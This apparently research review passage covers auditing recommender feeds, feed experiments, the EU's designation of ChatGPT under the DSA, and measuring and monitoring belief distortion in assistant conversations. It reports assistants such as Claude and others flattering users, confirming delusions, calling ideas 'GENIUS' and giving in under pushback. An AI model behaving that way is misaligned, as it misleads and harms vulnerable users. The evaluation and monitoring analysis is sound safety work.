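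Cen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two coins, each flipped ten times. One coin can represent the baseline feed and the other the platform's feed, with heads representing a post in favour of a new tax. For a coin, *I* = 1 ÷ (*θ*(1 − *θ*)), where *θ* is the share of heads. With ten flips, the threshold is (2 ÷ 10) × 3.84 = 0.77.

Suppose the baseline feed has four posts in favour of the tax and the platform's feed has seven. The squared difference is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. The Fisher information is 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76 for the platform's feed and 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6) = 4.17 for the baseline. The larger result is 0.09 × 4.76 = 0.43, which is below 0.77, so the platform passes. The same calculation with other feeds gives:

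| Baseline posts in favour | Platform posts in favour | Larger result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.77 | Pass |
| 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | Fail |
| 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | Fail |
| 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.43 | 0.08 | Fail |

Going from six posts on one side to nine fails the audit, although going from four to seven passes. This is because a feed with nine posts on one side is nearly uniform, which makes a gap easier to detect. A platform can therefore pass more easily by keeping its feeds mixed, which Cen and colleagues see as a useful side effect.

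The last row matters in practice because a tilt that could be chance in ten posts is very unlikely to be chance in a hundred. An auditor who examined only short feeds could therefore keep passing a platform that tilted all of them slightly.

### How an audit can limit influence without observing anyone

In the coin example, the platform can affect a user's vote only through the posts it shows. If no statistical test on the posts can distinguish the two feeds, then no test on the user's later decisions can either, because those decisions contain no extra information about which feed the user saw.

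*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) explains this with an imaginary "most gullible user", who believes exactly what the feed suggests. After seeing seven posts out of ten in favour of the tax, this user puts support at 70 percent. Real people usually follow the feed less closely, because they already have opinions, distrust what they read or only skim the headlines. If an auditor can't tell the gullible user's beliefs after one feed from those after the other, other people's beliefs should be at least as hard to tell apart. The auditor therefore doesn't need to collect real people's beliefs, votes or purchases.

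A platform can pass the audit even when its choice of posts could substantially influence a user. In the first row of the table, the gullible user would finish at 40 percent with one feed and 70 percent with the other, but the platform passes because ten posts are too few to rule out chance. The audit's mathematical guarantee is also only approximate for real feeds, because it assumes a large number of posts, each drawn independently from the type of model the auditor chose. If that model only counts posts for and against the tax, the audit would not detect a platform that always picked the most frightening ones.

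The audit doesn't check whether the baseline is good either. Someone who follows only conspiracy theorists has a baseline feed full of conspiracy theories, and the platform can pass the audit by showing more of them. Cen and colleagues accept this as a consequence of leaving the choice to users, and they recommend other rules alongside the audit.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

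Field experiments measure influence by changing the feeds of randomly chosen participants and then asking all participants the same questions. Most such experiments on politics have measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. Participants usually rate their warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

The best-known early experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change Facebook and Instagram. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the changes: limiting reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, removing political adverts and bringing back the chronological feed. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes measured, but people with the chronological feed saw substantially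 different political content and used the platforms less.

Later researchers found ways to change feeds without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X who installed a browser extension. The extension changed nothing for three days, then reordered some people's feeds as they browsed for the next seven. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension either moved these posts down or added more of them.

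People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. Surveys inside the feed also found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but the researchers could no longer detect this difference after the experiment.

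Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' normal feeds with five alternatives. One added news from 95 credible outlets, and another promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. As part of that change, the gap between the parties on the thermometer fell by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for political violence.

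An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is very small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, points out that 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. It also argues that a platform could have a larger effect by changing feeds on phones, which the extension could not reach.

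*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for choosing a baseline. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before, and 4,965 people completed the study.

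Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect, even though that group was about three times as large. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

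Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. The two groups of users may also have differed in other ways, since the algorithmic feed was the default and most people on the chronological feed had chosen it. Either way, the result changes how to read the experiments with Meta, because they tested what happens when an algorithm is turned off, which can be a poor measure of the effects it has already had.

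### Why plausible forecasts were not enough

Meta's platforms showed people a lot of like-minded content, but reducing it did not detectably change their politics on average. Many people had reasonably expected such content to drive polarisation, because an algorithm responds to agreement by showing more of the same.

Experts also had trouble predicting which changes would work. A panel of judges helped Stray and colleagues select five feeds with good theoretical support, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. Only one of those four had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually. The fifth feed, which added news mainly to improve people's knowledge, also had a significant effect. Its estimated effect was the largest of the five, although the experiment was too small to rank them reliably.

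The number of posts moved or added did not predict the size of the effect either. Piccardi and colleagues moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down one group's feeds and added 11 a day to the other group's, yet the two changes had effects of similar size. A forecaster that multiplied the number of posts by a fixed effect per post would have been badly wrong about at least one of the groups.

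These were mostly predictions about whole populations, based on general theories. A forecast based on one person's conversation draws on more information, so forecasts for chat may succeed where these failed. Still, the failures show that a company should test its forecasts against randomised experiments before trusting them, even when the explanation behind a forecast sounds convincing.

Such tests should need fewer people for chat, because single conversations have produced much larger effects than weeks of altered feeds. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if each group has about 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² people, where *d* is the effect and *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. In PUPPET, the standard deviation of belief shifts was 22.4 points. If that figure is typical, detecting an average effect of 12 points takes about 56 people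 per group. Costello and colleagues found an effect of roughly that size when a chatbot argued about conspiracy theories. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 2,000 people per group. A company with millions of users could easily run either experiment, as long as enough of them agreed to rate their beliefs.

### Does European law now require audits of ChatGPT?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create. These include harm to elections, public security, minors and mental well-being. Providers also face independent audits every year, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes, and fines of up to 6 percent of global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

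According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), approved outside researchers can also request data to study systemic risk or the company's efforts to reduce it. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers have a right only to data that anyone can see on the service's interface.

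On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT belongs to this group as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so they did not yet apply in early December 2026.

It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT they will cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can, among other things, answer prompts by searching the web. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function each month, but many conversations involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the decision as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less certain, because the decision does not seem to separate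 ChatGPT's functions and the law also requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", which might include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

The retired engineer's conversation is an example of this gap. If ChatGPT searched the web to answer his first question about the speed of light, the rules would probably apply to that answer, but they might not apply to the two hundred messages of encouragement that followed.

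Even a broad interpretation might not lead anyone to measure influence. None of the duties that Vermeulen and Lemoine describe requires OpenAI to run a randomised experiment, and a risk assessment could rely on the kind of plausible theory that failed for Facebook. The right to public data is less useful for chat than for social media, because almost nothing people write to an assistant is public. Approved researchers could learn the most from tests in which OpenAI gives randomly chosen users different versions of ChatGPT, if it runs such tests and has to share them.

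### Where the comparison with chat breaks down

A recommender chooses from posts that other people wrote, so an auditor can compare two selections from the same collection, such as a ranked feed and a chronological one. An assistant writes every reply itself, so the auditor has no existing collection of replies from which to make a neutral selection like the chronological feed.

Replies within a conversation also depend on one another. The engineer's tenth message responds to the assistant's ninth reply, which responds to what he wrote before that. The audit by Cen and colleagues treats posts as independent draws, which would be badly wrong for a delusional spiral. Privacy also makes auditing harder, because outsiders can't see real conversations unless users share them or the company gives access.

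One version of the audit does transfer fairly well to assistants. Cen and Shah originally designed their test to compare the feeds of two users who differ in a single respect, and Cen and colleagues introduced the baseline feed later. The original test could check, for example, a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. An auditor could write two versions of a question to an assistant, one from a supporter of the new tax and one from an opponent, and collect 100 separate first replies to each. If 70 of the replies to the supporter favoured the tax, compared with 40 of the replies to the opponent, the assistant would fail, as the platform did in the last row of the coin table.

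This is a statistical form of the reversal test for flattery, and the replies are independent because each comes from a new conversation. It needs no real users and no baseline, but it only covers the first reply. To test the 200th message, the auditor would have to invent the user's side of a long conversation, and language models are not yet reliable at playing people whose beliefs change.

Researchers can run experiments more easily on chatbots than on feeds. To change a feed on X, Piccardi and colleagues had to build software that intercepted posts on their way to the user, and it worked only in a desktop browser. Anyone with access to a language model can set up a chatbot, assign volunteers to different versions of it and record their beliefs, as the PUPPET researchers did. But volunteers discussing a study's topic with a chatbot may behave differently than they would with an assistant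 they have used privately for a year.

### Choosing a baseline for a conversation

Chat has no obvious baseline, so someone has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether a conversation looks harmful. As an example, the table compares the retired engineer's final belief of 85 with invented figures for what he might have believed otherwise.

| Baseline | His rating under the baseline | Effect of the conversation |
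|---|---|---|
| His starting belief | 15 | +70 |
| No conversation | 20 | +65 |
| A web search | 30 | +55 |
| A web forum with other amateur physicists | 60 | +25 |
| A more sceptical assistant | 5 | +80 |
| An equally flattering assistant | 85 | 0 |

The user's starting belief is the simplest baseline, and it matches the first safe shift of Carroll and colleagues. Measuring against it counts everything the user learns as the assistant's influence and misses cases where the assistant leaves a false belief uncorrected. Their second safe shift, the random feed, has no sensible equivalent in chat, since random replies would not be a conversation.

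Having no conversation is the easiest alternative to test, using control groups like those in *DeliberationBench* and the study by Frantzi and colleagues. This baseline suits topics that the user would otherwise have forgotten. It is less realistic for someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, because they would have looked elsewhere.

People would often have searched the web instead of asking an assistant, so web search may be the fairest comparison for factual questions. But Gauthier and colleagues cite evidence that the order of search results can itself influence political beliefs. Search engines also now put AI-written summaries on their results pages, so a company that used search as its baseline would partly be comparing one AI system with another. The baseline would also shift whenever the search engine changed.

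The most convenient baseline for a company is another model, because it can randomly give some users the old version of its assistant and others the new one. This comparison can't reveal faults that both versions share. In *DeliberationBench*, for example, comparing the six models only with each other might have suggested that they had almost no influence. Their influence became visible only when their users were compared with the group who talked about travel.

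Before releasing a model, a company should therefore test it against at least two control groups, one that uses the old model and one that has no relevant conversation. For medical and other factual questions, a third group could search the web.

A monitor of live conversations is used more specifically to decide whether to step in, so its most useful baseline is what would happen after a flag, such as a switch to a more sceptical assistant. If the switch wouldn't change the engineer's belief, the flag doesn't help him, however much his belief has already shifted. Randomly switching assistants partway through conversations could show whether switching changes users' beliefs.

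In the experiment on X, turning on the algorithm changed some people's opinions, but turning it off had no detectable effect on others who had already used it. Similarly, switching assistants at message forty might change nothing because the earlier messages had already convinced the user. Finding no effect from the switch therefore wouldn't show that the first assistant was harmless. To measure the effect of the whole conversation, a company has to assign people to different assistants from the first message.

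## How often do real conversations seem to distort what users believe?

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 of them. This is the closest thing to a large-scale count, but it doesn't show how many users' beliefs were actually distorted, because the researchers judged transcripts and nobody asked the users what they believed before or after. Experiments with volunteers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's belief, but they can't show how often harmful conversations happen among an assistant's ordinary users.

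### What the study looked for

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their three categories with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs about reality by convincing her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It could distort her value judgements by pressing her to put economic needs above the forest when she doesn't rank them that way. Or it could distort her actions if it drafts a public comment that misstates her position and she sends it because she is short of time.

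The researchers use a visit to the doctor to explain what they mean by potential. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential for harm exists even if the doctor never abuses that control.

Each category has a four-level scale. For beliefs about reality, the levels are:

- **None:** Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
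- **Mild:** Claude lets a minor error pass, such as a mistaken statistic.
- **Moderate:** Claude validates a questionable belief or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.

The rating also depends on how often this happens, how much is at stake, how confident Claude sounds and whether the user pushes back. In one severe example from the instructions, a man thinks he can predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest his life savings, and the assistant tells him he may have found a real advantage. Fiction and role-play don't count, so the novelist's leaflet would score "none".

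This mostly checks the content of whole conversations, with some attention to how the user reacts. It would probably have flagged the retired engineer's case, though perhaps not with the highest rating. One group of conversations rated moderate closely resembles his. In these, over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, Claude praised users' supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics with words such as "GENIUS".

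The study also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis.

### The rates

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations, or about 7 percent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these on all seven scales. Anthropic gives the results as follows:

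| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. Counting moderate cases as well raises the rate for beliefs to about 1 in 200.

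Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to Claude's authority in 1 in 3,900. Potential for distortion was generally more common where these factors were stronger.

Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

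When Claude seemed to distort users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with the user, and rarely by making things up. The distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else thinks or feels. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of text messages as proof that a person was in love with the user. A monitor built around public facts such as vaccine safety would miss many of these cases, and a fact-checker can't look up whether a colleague is in love. In most groups, the potential for distorted beliefs grew as the conversation went on, while the potential for distorted value judgements and actions more often stayed level.

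### How accurate are the ratings?

To check Claude's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time.

That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but errors of one level can badly skew the count for a rare category. About 0.4 percent of conversations had moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If Opus had mistakenly rated one in ten of those as severe, the mistakes would make up about half of the severe total. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suspected that false positives alone could exceed a rate this low. Fifty conversations are too few to show whether false positives inflated the severe total, especially since the researchers picked them from user feedback and deliberately oversampled severe cases.

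There were also errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the screening model threw out about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe in at least one category. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise, and 1 in 1,300 is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Signs that users were affected

For conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus also looked for evidence that the distortion had occurred, which the study calls "actualized" distortion. For beliefs, the user had to say they had acted on a false belief, or that the conversation had changed or strengthened it. "I'm convinced now" would count, but "that's interesting" would not. For actions, the user had to have done something because of Claude and then regretted it.

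Opus found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100). That is around 720 conversations, equivalent to a tenth of the number with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Actualized distortion of actions was rarer, at about 1 in 5,600, and often involved Claude-drafted messages to partners or relatives. Opus found no actualized distortion of value judgements.

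The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. But the figures could also be too high. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the classifier on. A summary of the cases also lists "this makes so much sense" as a sign that a user had adopted a belief, although under the rules "that makes sense" isn't enough.

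Even a correct label doesn't measure how much a conversation changed the user's belief. A man who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have moved from 20 to 90 on a belief scale, or only from 85 to 90. The label also doesn't show what he would have believed without Claude.

### What users and training reward

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers ran the same classifiers on 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Of the ratings, 80 percent were positive. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

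Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This is partly because the definition of distorted action required regret, while the definition of distorted belief did not. Still, a company can't rely on complaints to find satisfied users who have false beliefs.

Potential for distortion also became more common in the feedback, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase built up over months, which a new model alone would not easily explain. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude. Personal conversations may also have become a larger share of the feedback because a model that makes fewer coding mistakes attracts fewer complaints about code. A shift between topics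 can't fully explain the increase, since rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The researchers could not separate the other causes.

Training could make distorting replies more common if users prefer them. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. To test a preference model, the researchers wrote 360 conversations that invited a distorting reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took *N* replies and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling.

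Suppose half of the replies are distorting. If a preference model's scores are unrelated to distortion, its highest-scoring reply out of *N* will be distorting half the time, however large *N* is. If the model always scores distorting replies lower than the others, its highest-scoring reply will be distorting only when all *N* are, which for eight replies has a chance of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4 percent. Anthropic's standard preference model behaved much more like the first. Choosing its highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the rate of distortion.

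However, the test defined distortion broadly. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the assistant to decide what to do next. The preference model gave a score of 0.838 to a reply that firmly tells the user to eat and then return to work, and −0.139 to one that offers much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The study counts the first reply as supporting distortion, though most people would probably find it harmless. The result is therefore weak evidence about how training affects false beliefs.

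### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), examined the kind of conversation in which the risk seemed highest. It drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of those, the user asked what they should do in their own life.

A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under challenge and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, rising to 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18 percent compared with 9 percent). This complicates the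 earlier study's rule that pushback can lower a conversation's severity, because a user who argues may be defending a mistaken belief, and Claude may then give in.

Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios about relationships. It then had newer models continue from the opening part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things had changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic reported a further marked improvement with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The rates from December 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62 percent of conversations, may therefore be too high for Claude today.

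A sycophancy rate is even less direct evidence of changed beliefs than a rating of potential, because it describes only Claude's behaviour. In their voice experiment, Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and how much opinions changed. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing users afterwards.

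### What other companies and outsiders have measured

OpenAI has published a similar measurement for ChatGPT, but only as a relative change. Its GPT-5 documentation, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that sycophancy in early tests on real traffic fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. A 69 percent fall could be from 10 percent of replies to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. OpenAI has also estimated how many users show signs of distress. Platformer reports, for example, that 0.07 percent of users show signs of possible psychosis or mania in a given week. But these estimates count users with such signs regardless of the cause.

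Outside researchers can't sample private conversations at random, so they have had to study unusual ones. In the chat histories behind *The Dynamics of Delusion*, 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. All the users in that study had reported harm, so the figure doesn't show how common such conversations are. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) found that about 2.6 percent of the online discussion it examined concerned delusions linked to sycophancy. That figure doesn't show how common they are either, because people post about what worries them and one conversation can prompt hundreds of comments.

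Scripted tests avoid that problem by giving every model the same input. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface. Results differed considerably in the programming interface, which most automated tests use. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues had newer models from different companies continue excerpts from harmful conversations. GPT-5.4 attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 6.7 percent of replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 22.3 percent and Grok 4.20 in 49.1 percent. A rate measured on Claude therefore can't simply be applied to other assistants.

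### Turning potential into a measured effect

To find out how conversations rated "severe" affect what users believe, researchers would need belief ratings and a comparison group. Giving some people a more sceptical assistant from the start and comparing the severe conversations in each group would not be enough, because the sceptical assistant would produce few of them.

They could instead switch a random half of consenting users to the sceptical assistant mid-conversation, when a classifier first rates the conversation as severe. This would not measure any harm done before the switch.

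The experiment would need about 56 people per group to detect a 12-point difference, which means 112 severe conversations. If 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe, a company would have to screen about 146,000 to find them, a tenth of the number in *Who's in Charge?*.

Researchers would also need to measure beliefs in conversations that looked harmless. The table below uses the study's rates for reality distortion, but its chances of harm are invented.

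| Rated potential | Conversations per million | Invented chance that the conversation causes a harmful change of belief | Harmful changes per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 978,500 | 0.05% | 489 |
| Mild | 16,700 | 1% | 167 |
| Moderate | 4,100 | 10% | 410 |
| Severe | 770 | 30% | 231 |

With these numbers, severe conversations would cause less than a fifth of the harm, and conversations rated "none" would cause more than a third. Conversations rated "none" might include ones like those Chandra and colleagues modelled, in which every statement is true but the choice of which statements to include is misleading. If the chance of harm in the first row were zero, a classifier like Anthropic's could find nearly all the harm. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has collected belief ratings from a random sample of ordinary conversations.

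## How many flags would be false alarms?

Most flags would be false alarms unless the monitor made very few mistakes on harmless conversations. Severe cases seem so rare that wrongly flagging even 1 percent of other conversations would produce far more false alarms than there are severe cases.

### Precision when harm is rare

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor wrongly flags. Of all conversations, a share *br* are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless and flagged. Dividing the harmful flags by all the flags gives:

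precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. Suppose all of these are harmful and all others are harmless. A million conversations would then include about 769 harmful ones. A monitor with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag 761 of them, but it would also flag 9,992 of the 999,231 harmless conversations, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would raise about a million false alarms daily.

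| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 761 | 9,992 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 761 | 999 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 761 | 100 | 88% |
| 40% | 1% | 308 | 9,992 | 3% |

For half of the flags to be right, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one in every 1,300 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate.

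OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says in a footnote, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania are similarly rare, appearing in about one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages.

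The last row of the table uses the recall of a real classifier. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that a model trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0 percent of unsafe cases at a 1 percent false-positive rate. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its overall accuracy improved, but its recall at that false-positive rate fell to 13.8 percent. The PUPPET forecasters also wrote out their reasoning first, so a developer should check whether this lowers their recall at low false-positive rates too.

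Published test results can understate the share of flags that would be false alarms in actual use. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the monitor with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would have 99 percent precision. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety tool, therefore also reports what precision would be if only 1, 5 or 10 percent of messages were harmful.

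*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinician review of 600 randomly chosen user conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot already in use. Some of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six conversations. An AI judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Those five were less than 1 percent of the 594, but they meant that only 6 of the judge's 11 flags (55 percent) were right. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1 in 1,300, about 8 percent of flags would be right. Six cases are too few to establish the judge's recall, which could plausibly be as low as 54 percent.

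### Precision of a belief forecast

A forecast of belief shift has no false-positive rate until someone chooses a threshold. Suppose a company flags the 5 percent of conversations with the highest forecasts, hoping to find the 5 percent with the largest actual shifts. GPT-4o's forecasts in PUPPET had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual shifts. If forecasts and shifts are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and the correlation fully describes how they are related, the share of correct flags is:

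(1 ÷ 0.05) × ∫ φ(*x*) Φ((0.46*x* − 1.645) ÷ √(1 − 0.46²)) d*x* ≈ 0.22, for *x* from 1.645 to infinity

Here *x* is how many standard deviations a forecast is above average, and 1.645 is where the top 5 percent of a bell curve begins. φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. The Φ term is the chance that a conversation with forecast *x* is actually in the top 5 percent, which is about 21 percent for a forecast two standard deviations above average. The integral averages this chance over all flagged conversations.

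In a million conversations, the company would raise 50,000 flags, and about 11,000 would be right. That is more than four times as many as random flagging would find, but the other 39,000 flags would be false alarms, and the company would miss 39,000 of the largest shifts.

Many of the false alarms would be users whose shifts came close to the top 5 percent. With PUPPET's standard deviation of 22.4 points, the top 5 percent begins about 37 points above the average shift. The flagged users' mean shift would be about 21 points above the overall average, but about 15 percent of flagged users would have a below-average shift.

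The results are much worse for rarer targets. If the company flagged only the 769 highest forecasts in a million to find the 769 largest shifts, about 30 of those flags would be correct.

Real shifts do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only approximate. The median shift in PUPPET was near zero, and the average absolute shift was 15.7 points. A bell curve centred on zero with the same standard deviation would give an average absolute shift of about 18, which suggests that many people hardly moved and a few moved a long way. The ends of the scale also limit how far people can move. One correlation for everybody doesn't show how well the model forecasts the largest shifts, so the true precision could be higher or lower than 22 percent.

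Anyone could check the bell-curve calculation against Shen and colleagues' public dataset. The top 5 percent of their 1,035 participants is about 52 people, and the calculation predicts that about 11 of those people would also have one of the 52 highest forecasts. A monitor in use would probably do worse than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had each participant's true starting rating and the complete conversation.

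### Where the false alarms come from

Some false alarms are forecasting errors, such as mistaking a user's politeness for agreement. Others occur because the user already held the belief. Suppose a man who has thought for twenty years that the moon landings were faked asks, "Were the moon landings faked?" The monitor estimates his starting belief at 50 out of 100 and his final belief, correctly, at 95, so it forecasts a shift of 45 points when the real shift is zero. This may be a common mistake, because the users in Sharma and colleagues' study often came looking for confirmation. In one group of severe cases, people who already suspected that someone was watching them asked Claude questions such as "am I crazy?" Many of them became more convinced during the conversation, so the monitor would have to separate their existing suspicion from what Claude added. A flag may not be a mistake even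 when the belief didn't shift, if a better source would have corrected it.

A monitor can also correctly forecast a harmless change, and it would have many chances to do so. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The simulated users asked questions based on Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. In one version of the test, the researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then searched the replies for 40 persuasion techniques.

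It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3 percent. In the mental health conversations, 53.1 percent of replies contained encouragement. Of the popular human answers to the same Reddit posts, 63.4 percent contained a technique.

The list of techniques is so broad that giving a reason counts as persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that using a technique doesn't mean it worked. Their users were simulated, so nobody's beliefs could change. The audit does show that assistants try to influence people in almost every ordinary exchange, mostly by giving reasons. Many of the resulting changes of belief will be ones the user wanted.

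This sets a limit on precision that better forecasting can't remove. Suppose a monitor forecasts every shift perfectly and flags the largest 5 percent, or 50,000 in a million conversations. Even if those flags include all 769 harmful conversations, precision is only 1.5 percent. To do better, the monitor has to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, using standards such as accuracy and process.

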